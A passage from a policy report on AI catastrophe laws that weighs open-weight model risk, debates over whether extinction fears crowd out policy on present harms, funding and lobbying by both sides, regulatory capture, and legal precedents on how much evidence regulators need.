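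This argument is much weaker against rules for companies that keep their models closed, because those companies usually reach a dangerous capability first. It also barely applies to an accident in a company's own laboratory, where the Hugging Face hack began.

The other conclusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor have argued for, is that defences must be built during the gap. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network in April 2026. With a gap of six to seven months, an open model of similar ability would have been due in October or November. The two OpenAI models that solved AISI's hardest simulation on December 1 would have open equivalents by about mid-2027. A browser maker can do a lot in six months, but a hospital or an electricity company may need years to replace old systems.

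Governments can help defenders prepare before open models catch up. Cybersecurity Dive describes a federal bill that would make AI companies give maintainers of open-source software access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. Laws that make companies publish what their new models can do could also help, by giving everyone else several months' notice of what open models will soon do, though redactions may weaken the warning.

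### What openness is good for

Supporters of open weights say publishing them helps research, and the tests described above are some evidence of this. Anyone can download a published model and examine it without the developer's permission, whereas METR needed OpenAI's agreement to investigate the company's models after the hack. Import AI (2026) reports that AISI was waiting for Kimi K3's weights to become public so it could run its cyber comparison. In a statement collected by Context Fund, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.ai, argued that SB 1047 could make AI less safe by reducing transparency and collaboration.

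Another claimed benefit of open-weight models is competition. Interconnects AI counts only four substantial providers of closed models and many more developers of open ones, and describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a given task. In 2024 Meta, which then published its own models' weights, warned California legislators that SB 1047 would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). But Interconnects AI finds that users concentrate on a few open models, and that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open models therefore seem to lower prices most for work that closed models could do some months earlier.

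Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and their governments. The export-control directive of June 2026 cut off people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, but nobody could have withdrawn a downloaded model in the same way. This protects law-abiding foreign businesses and criminals alike, so legislators cannot remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

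American companies that sell closed models would gain customers from a ban on Chinese open ones, whether or not the ban improved safety. Legislators should therefore get their evidence of marginal risk from people who have no stake in the answer.

A developer can reduce the danger by offering a model only as a hosted service for a few months, then publishing the weights if nothing alarming has happened. Researchers and small businesses would get the weights later, but the developer would find some of the problems while it could still fix them.

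## Whether catastrophe bills displace other AI policy

Critics of catastrophe laws often say that fear of extinction has distorted AI policy. Some argue that attention to hypothetical disasters leaves less for people whom AI is already harming. Others argue that rich donors or AI companies have funded efforts to spread the fear, or are exploiting it to get rules that suit them. The evidence is good on what worries the public and fairly good on who spends money, but there is very little on how legislators divide their time.

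### Extinction headlines and present harms

The complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from other problems is older than any of the laws. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. After the warnings of September 2026, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that executives who talk of apocalypse are asking the public to ignore data centres and military AI while they themselves grow very rich.

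If talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, people who read about extinction should worry less about those harms. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

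The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
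| How serious they would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of those would look significant by luck at the usual 5% level. The drop of 0.42, the only result that favours the critics, just missed significance after the correction and did not reappear when they repeated the test on a larger sample. The June result is compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so extinction stories may distract people a little, but a large effect is unlikely. In every group, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

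These experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, and years of coverage might have a larger effect. A bigger limitation is that participants can give bioweapons a higher score without giving deepfakes a lower one, whereas a committee chair with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

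Voters, at least, still cared about present harms in November 2026. Two months after the extinction warnings, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### What the states have passed

Laws aimed at catastrophe appear to be a small share of new state AI laws, which suggests that catastrophe has not taken over the legislative agenda. Curl and Rozenshtein note that states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's total, and that almost 150 became law. These totals are not broken down by subject, but the two prominent 2025 laws that target catastrophic risk, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, make up a little over 1% of the laws passed. Even if a careful count found five more, the share would be below 5%.

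Curl and Rozenshtein's survey of existing law, from March 2026, gives a better idea of what legislators have been doing instead.

| Subject | Laws in place |
|---|---|
| Faked intimate images | Nearly all states, plus a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Deceptive AI content in election campaigns | More than half of the states |
| Discrimination by automated systems | A broad law in Colorado, a hiring law in Illinois, employment regulations in California |
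| Facial recognition by police | Limits in several states, including Massachusetts |
| Jobs and pay | A Tennessee law protecting performers' voices; many states have only recently set up advisory groups |
| Catastrophic risk | California and New York |

Legislators have not neglected deepfakes, but their record on discrimination and employment is much thinner, so that is the better place to look for evidence of crowding out. Yet attention to extinction did not make the problems there harder to solve. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's, and Colorado delayed its own law until at least June 2026. One technical obstacle, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, is that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. Nor does attention to extinction explain why some laws on present harms passed and then failed in court. Federal judges blocked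 election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they might restrict parody and satire.

Displacement is harder to rule out for child safety. Senator Ted Cruz and the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental controls and limit children under 13 to family accounts. Hashim reports in *Government control of AI has begun* that people on both sides of the AI safety debate thought the bill unlikely to reach the floor. Cruz was also one of the three senators negotiating over frontier AI in September. If his staff had to choose between the two subjects, work on one could easily have delayed the other, and a count of bills would not show the delay.

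### What a count of bills misses

A count of bills gives the same weight to a two-page bill on fake campaign videos and to SB 1047, which went through months of argument and five amended versions before the governor vetoed it. Catastrophe's share of AI policy in 2024 was certainly far above 1% if measured in newspaper columns or lobbyists' hours. A governor may also be willing to fight the technology industry only once in a session, so a catastrophe bill could use up support needed for a bill on hiring software.

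A small test came in September 2026, when more than 100 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess because of the "AI crisis". Johnson called off the next day's votes, and the House was expected to stay away until after the November elections, according to a reporter's post quoted in *Snap Out of It* (Stewartson, 2026). Stewartson found the Democrats' reason absurd, given everything else that was wrong in the country. The extinction warnings had gotten the Democrats' attention, but they cannot have taken floor time from other AI problems, because the House gave no floor time to AI of any kind during those weeks.

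A researcher could test whether catastrophe bills displace other AI policy by comparing legislatures that debated a frontier bill with similar ones that did not, and counting the hearing hours that other AI subjects received before and after. California seems able to handle both kinds of bill, since about 30 other AI bills were pending alongside SB 1047, by Wiener's count. But California has a full-time legislature with a large staff, and a state whose lawmakers meet for two months a year might have to drop something.

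Federal preemption can displace other AI policy much more directly. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan was aimed partly at catastrophic risk, but it would also have overridden California's rule on disclosing training data. Their narrower July bill avoids this by overriding state law only on subjects where the bill itself imposes duties.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, made the best-known accusation that money lies behind the alarm. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. The next month, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the writers who had called the alarm about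 AI a "technopanic". Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, and she estimates that a few donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing it. She names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

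These donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given sum of money. Some of its members prioritize preventing human extinction. Some of the donors also had a financial interest in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and FTX also invested in the company.

Without the $1 billion, fewer think tanks would be writing model bills. But the money covers many years and pays for technical research as well as advocacy. Open Philanthropy, for example, has funded work on alignment and says it aims to manage AI's risks while realising its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share a vocabulary but are fragmented. Weiss-Blatt maintains that the movement is "a top down one".

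Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their media, their governments and their recent economic growth, and any of these could account for much of the gap. Adelstein objected that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about. The Zurich experiments support him, since participants in 2024 still thought the everyday harms more likely than extinction. If a billion dollars had been spent on making Americans afraid of extinction, it had surprisingly little effect.

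Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. In the same debate, a critic blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that distrust came mainly from the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised, and that he favoured rules that left room for open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026).

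### Money against regulation, and for it

Companies and investors who oppose strict rules have spent heavily too. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its other main donors.

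A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go towards elections. So Sacks is right that an AI company is paying to promote AI regulation, but his suggestion that the money is all on one side is less well supported.

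AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. The most expensive was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent advocate of regulation without getting an opponent of it as the nominee.

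The industry's side did no better in the autumn. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge attributes this to the industry discovering how unpopular it was. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

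Voters could not easily have learned what the advertisements were for. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Trump's movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke federal disclosure rules.

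Comparing these figures with Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion does not show which side is richer, because hers covers years of research grants and these cover a single election cycle. Neither includes ordinary lobbying. Federal lobbying reports list the issues a company worked on but give only one total for the quarter, so readers cannot tell how much the company spent trying to defeat a particular bill.

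Each side also spends effort exposing the other's funding. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. He argues that industry insiders are promoting the claim that the AI safety campaign is bought. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism like any other powerful interest.

A claim can be true even if the person making it has something to gain. Companies that make seat belts profit when governments require them, and seat belts still save lives. Motive matters when legislators have to take someone's word, such as on how dangerous an unreleased model is. It matters much less when the evidence is a simulated network attack that a government laboratory ran itself, or the text of a bill that anyone can read.

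### The left's version

Writers on the left tell a different story about the same companies. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly, argued during the September alarm that executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" and were using it to set their own rules. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) he pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, that the leading companies were probably unprofitable, and that they faced fierce competition from one another and from cheap Chinese models. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspected that the enormous cost of the race was the real reason for wanting to slow it down. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, also thinks that the companies fear competition more than their models. The idea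 has admirers on the right as well, among them Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*

The suspicion rests on sound economics. Suppose two companies each have to spend $20 billion on a new model to avoid losing customers to the other. A company that stops alone loses customers, but if both agree to stop, each keeps its customers and saves $20 billion. The agreement is therefore profitable even if the danger is imaginary, and customers wait longer for better products. Amodei's essay proposed that leading companies coordinate their pace. Antitrust law forbids such agreements, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

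Anthropic's finances only partly fit the theory. Its October filing shows that it was not short of money, but a company committed to buying so much computing power could still benefit from a slower race.

Wimbish and Dayen ask why Congress should panic when it "could just use existing laws". The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes a similar complaint in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that AI companies say their products may cause mass destruction and then ask for immunity from collusion law, their own regulator, and preemption of state laws. Sirota (2026), drawing on Stoller, adds that liability laws have limited the risks of new technologies before.

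Existing law is already being used against AI companies. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American copyright cases over AI and is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. But these suits come after the harm. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, raises this objection to Lina Khan's view that existing law, the courts and the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to head, can deal with dangerous AI products. If lawsuits after the harm were enough, he says, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for buildings and electrical goods.

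These writers mostly object to self-regulation and legal immunity. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets companies coordinate, and both take some control over disclosure away from developers. The left's argument therefore counts far more against an antitrust exemption and broad preemption than against existing state laws. Someone who accepts the whole argument could consistently want a stricter catastrophe law that relies on government inspectors instead of company promises.

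### Scott Alexander's three arguments

In October 2026 Alexander answered the various accusations of a corporate plot and pronounced all of them "clearly false". He gave three reasons.

The first is that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites the AI Impacts survey of mostly academic researchers, and he lists people who were willing to give up money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and put the danger at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

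This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It does not quite show that outsiders are *just as* worried, because the survey figure he quotes does not compare company employees with everyone else, and he chose the individual examples himself. It also does little to answer Sacks, who complains about philanthropists funding people outside the companies.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction by AI. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI laboratories working with an international body, and later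 recalled that Brockman kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money and win.

The history makes it very hard to believe that Amodei is pretending. It counts especially against the cartel theory, because he recommended cooperation among laboratories years before he owned part of one. But a sincere person can still gain from a policy. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors for a day. The chief executive of an AI company can have both motives. Amodei's beliefs in 2013 cannot show whether the details of a bill his company supports in 2026 favour the company.

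The third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells the public its product may kill everyone invites lawsuits and hostile legislation, and makes investors nervous. According to Wimbish and Dayen, Altman ruled out selling OpenAI shares to the public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". Critics who say that Amodei's warnings turned the public against AI can't easily claim that the same warnings are clever advertising.

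AI companies could be advertising to a different audience, though. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning about AI's extraordinary power is also a claim about what it can do. A warning that frightens a voter may impress a finance director who is deciding which model to buy. Executives also pursue bad strategies fairly often, as Leading the Future's donors had just demonstrated, so a plan's foolishness is only modest evidence that nobody had it. Alexander's arguments defeat the theory that AI companies made up the danger, but not the milder theory that executives who are truly afraid also prefer the safety rules that cost them least.

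### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which would be strange if the safety movement were a lobby working for Anthropic. Amodei had signed the same nonprofit's 2023 statement on extinction. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the new statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

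The signers also disagree with one another about a lot. They include Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for a pause, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker also signed, and a few days later he was careful to distinguish AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Given these disagreements, the statement is little evidence of which laws the signers would support. It does show that people can distrust Anthropic whether or not they expect extinction.

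The movement had been arguing over the company's strategy for weeks. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defended a fallback for a world in which no global pause is possible. Companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they could, then use their lead for safety research before rivals caught up. He opposed the view, which he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), that such companies must stop whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop.

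Vitalik Buterin (2026) objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's fallback is in practice the same as a nationalist race for dominance, since in both cases the self-declared good side accelerates first. Buterin is on Weiss-Blatt's list of donors supposedly paying for Anthropic's regulatory strategy, yet he publicly attacked the plan that, of all those under discussion, would suit Anthropic best. Shared donors clearly do not produce a shared position on the company, though they may still influence which subjects get studied.

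Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitments and will not stop alone, but it asks for a law binding every company. It may sincerely believe that stopping alone would only let its rivals pull ahead. It may also want to sound responsible without giving anything up until Congress acts, which Congress has so far failed to do.

### A test for regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the regulated industry, because a few firms with a great deal at stake will work harder to shape a rule than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) explains that firms can capture a regulator without bribery, by knowing more than it does, hiring its staff or deciding what gets discussed. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for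 one technology usually entrench established firms.

A law gives its sponsor an advantage over competitors if it raises their costs by more than the sponsor's, and by enough for the sponsor to win customers from them. The low cost of SB 53 doesn't by itself rule this out. In the earlier rough example, compliance cost a company of Anthropic's size $8 million a year. At a 20% profit margin, the company would recover that by taking $40 million in sales from its rivals, which is less than 0.1% of its revenue, so a cynical company would willingly accept the cost to win those sales.

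It is hard to identify rivals who would lose sales. OpenAI and Google have to write the same documents and can afford them just as easily. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the heavier duties, and one that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt from everything. Compliance would take the largest share of revenue at companies just above the $500 million threshold, but few if any frontier developers are that small. Anthropic does have one advantage, because it already publishes safety plans and so has less new work to do than a competitor that never wrote any. Asking which rivals would lose sales gives very different results for other rules.

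| Rule | Whose costs it raises most | Fit with capture |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers without an existing safety plan | Weak |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending | Weak, unless the largest firms shape the auditors' standards |
| SB 1047's shutdown duty of April 2024 | Developers of open-weight models | Strong, whatever its sponsors intended |
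| A ban on Chinese open models | Foreign competitors of American companies | Strong |

Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter article, argues that nearly everyone qualified to audit a frontier model works at one of the companies or at an institution they fund, so federal audits would turn Anthropic's existing practices into law. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the pool of experts is small and the FRONTIER Act depends heavily on private verifiers. Congress could reduce the risk by barring auditors from taking jobs at companies they have recently audited, and by having the government choose each company's auditor.

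Secrecy can also protect incumbents. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated. His argument applies to restrictions on who may use a model, such as the June export controls, but not to a law that mainly makes large companies publish information.

Stigler's theory applies to weak laws as well as strict ones. A federal statute that overrode the state rules and put little in their place would save every frontier developer money, while the public would bear more of the losses from any accident. Leading the Future's donors have at least as concentrated an interest in that outcome as Anthropic has in an audit requirement.

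## How much proof lawmakers should require

In the 1970s and 1980s, American courts and agencies argued over how much evidence an official needs before restricting a chemical or approving a risky project. Their answers are useful for AI because those courts and agencies had to act on real but incomplete evidence.

### Leaded gasoline

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 to make engines more efficient. Nobody disputed that lead was poisonous in high doses, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flaking paint, so scientists could not isolate the harm from exhaust. They had no unexposed population for comparison and could not ethically expose volunteers to harmful doses. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead in gasoline anyway, under a law covering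 fuel additives that "will endanger the public health or welfare".

The manufacturers sued, and at first they won. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a panel of judges required the EPA to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

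Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that people can be endangered without being harmed, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. He also refused to require that the harm be probable. He argued that danger depends on both probability and severity, so regulation can be justified by either a small risk of a great harm or a large risk of a smaller one. The break-even formula rests on the same idea. Wright let the EPA draw conclusions from incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

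Wright relied partly on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. The theory that people could get cancer by drinking the water was unproved, but an appeals court ordered the dumping to stop. The court gave the company a reasonable time to comply because the risk was somewhat remote. Wright also noted that another part of the Clean Air Act required proof of actual harm before the EPA could set national air-quality standards, and he thought this reasonable because such standards caused considerable disruption. In both examples, the amount of proof required depended on how much the government was going to demand.

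### Benzene

The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical found in fuels and solvents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies linked benzene to leukaemia at high exposures, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best". OSHA relied instead on a general policy of presuming that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and then setting the lowest limit that industry could manage. OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million, and that only 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result.

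Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side), held that OSHA had reversed the burden of proof. The agency first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left a significant risk. Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he said OSHA need not wait for deaths. He considered odds of one in a billion clearly insignificant but thought a reasonable person might well act on odds of one in a thousand. Industry witnesses had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. That is about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, and Stevens left open whether that risk was significant.

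An agency applying the benzene test to AI could easily argue that the risk of extinction is significant, since even the superforecasters' low estimate, 0.38% by 2100, is about one in 260. Showing that the estimate is sound would be much harder, because the agency, like OSHA, would need substantial evidence, and a forecaster's judgement is poor evidence of that kind. The agency would have a better case on cyberattacks, where it could at least cite measurements of what models can do.

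### Environmental reviews and the worst case

American agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. A 1978 rule from the White House Council on Environmental Quality required them to obtain any important missing information unless the cost was exorbitant. If they wanted to proceed without it, they had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

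The council dropped the worst-case requirement in 1986, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency had to admit what it did not know, explain why the gap mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and assess the likely effects using methods that scientists generally accept. It still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible evidence and not based on "pure conjecture". Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, described this as replacing worst-case analysis with a probability threshold, and doubted that the change would improve reviews much unless agencies also changed how they prepared them.

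Neither version is in force today. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the council had based its power to bind other agencies. The council withdrew all its review rules that year and made the withdrawal final in January 2026 (Council on Environmental Quality, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The statute remains in force, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The council withdrew the rules because it lacked legal authority, so the withdrawal does not show that the 1986 standard was bad.

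That standard would suit AI fairly well. It would cover a disaster that nobody has yet observed, but not one that somebody has merely imagined. The duty to obtain missing information, which the 1986 change kept, is just as relevant. Testing a frontier model costs little compared with building it, so a developer could rarely call the cost exorbitant.

### Why legislatures have more freedom

These precedents apply to agencies and reviews of their decisions, not to legislatures. California's legislators did not have to prove a significant risk before passing SB 53, and Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act on weaker evidence than OSHA had about benzene. But when legislators give an agency power over AI, they also choose how much it must prove. In the leaded gasoline case, the House version of the law had required specific findings from medical and scientific evidence. Congress dropped that requirement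 from the final law, and Wright treated the omission as permission for the agency to act on less than certain facts.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that wording could matter in the same way. A judge who reasoned like Wright might accept a small chance of an enormous harm as a catastrophic risk, but "imminent" suggests that the danger must also be close. The sponsors could prevent years of litigation by stating whether a 1% chance of a disaster within a month would qualify. Wright also deferred heavily to the EPA's reading of the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so agencies now have more reason to want clear wording.

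### The California report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom requested expert advice, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) delivered in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the project's three leaders. The report took no position on any particular legislation, but it argued that evidence is not limited to observed harm and also includes historical comparisons, computer models, simulations, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave.

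Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But physicists had a well-tested theory of how the bomb worked, and AI researchers have no such theory for their systems. The example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but not that predictions about AI are good enough.

The energy industry's history shows that models can be useful evidence decades before most of the damage occurs. A report for the American Petroleum Institute warned in 1968 that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The public would have benefited from seeing the researchers' models.

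The tobacco case supports disclosure but is less relevant to acting on forecasts, because smokers were already dying. By 1954 one study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to a settlement estimated to cost them at least $200 billion over its first 25 years.

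The report's third main case is the internet, whose designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another. Researchers had warned about its weak security for years before 1988, when a student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines online. The program copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became much harder to fix once businesses depended on the network. The Morris incident is the closest parallel to the Hugging Face hack, since both happened early, did limited damage and exposed a wider problem.

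Bommasani and colleagues also describe pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but 65% of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them in 1984. None of the six histories involves a false alarm, and a legislator who read only about dangers that turned out to be real would overestimate how often early warnings are right. The cases are therefore better evidence for making companies share what they know than for trusting any particular forecast.

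The findings at the start of SB 53 cite the working group's principles with approval. The law also follows the report's advice on published safety information, incident reporting and whistleblowers. Legislators dropped outside evaluation, which the report also recommended, from the final text. The report probably made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, but Wiener had already included all of these ideas in SB 1047.

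### The evidence dilemma

The first International AI Safety Report, published in early 2025 and quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, describes an *evidence dilemma* in which policymakers may have to make decisions about fast-moving AI without much scientific evidence. If they act early, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden jump in capability could even make the danger impossible to reduce.

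The dilemma is much worse for some laws than for others. A legislature can quickly repeal a reporting duty, but a ban that drives researchers abroad is hard to undo. A law can also ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several such measures because AI companies hold most of the information. They cite a 2024 index that scored major developers on how open they were with the public. The average score was 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

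### The argument over "evidence-based AI policy"

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both said they wanted policy based on evidence, so the phrase does little to resolve their disagreement until someone defines it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, which can include theory and simulation. It defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts as rigorous evidence accumulates.

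In a 2025 article in the journal *Science*, Bommasani, Li and other researchers argued that evidence should shape AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety, protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith, and monitor harm after release.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist then at MIT, and two co-authors warned that year that calls for evidence can become a way to avoid acting. If a government regulates only the dangers researchers have proved, it will neglect those that are new or hard to study, and a company can prolong the delay by keeping its information secret. They compared such calls to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' requests for more research. They proposed 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study AI risks.

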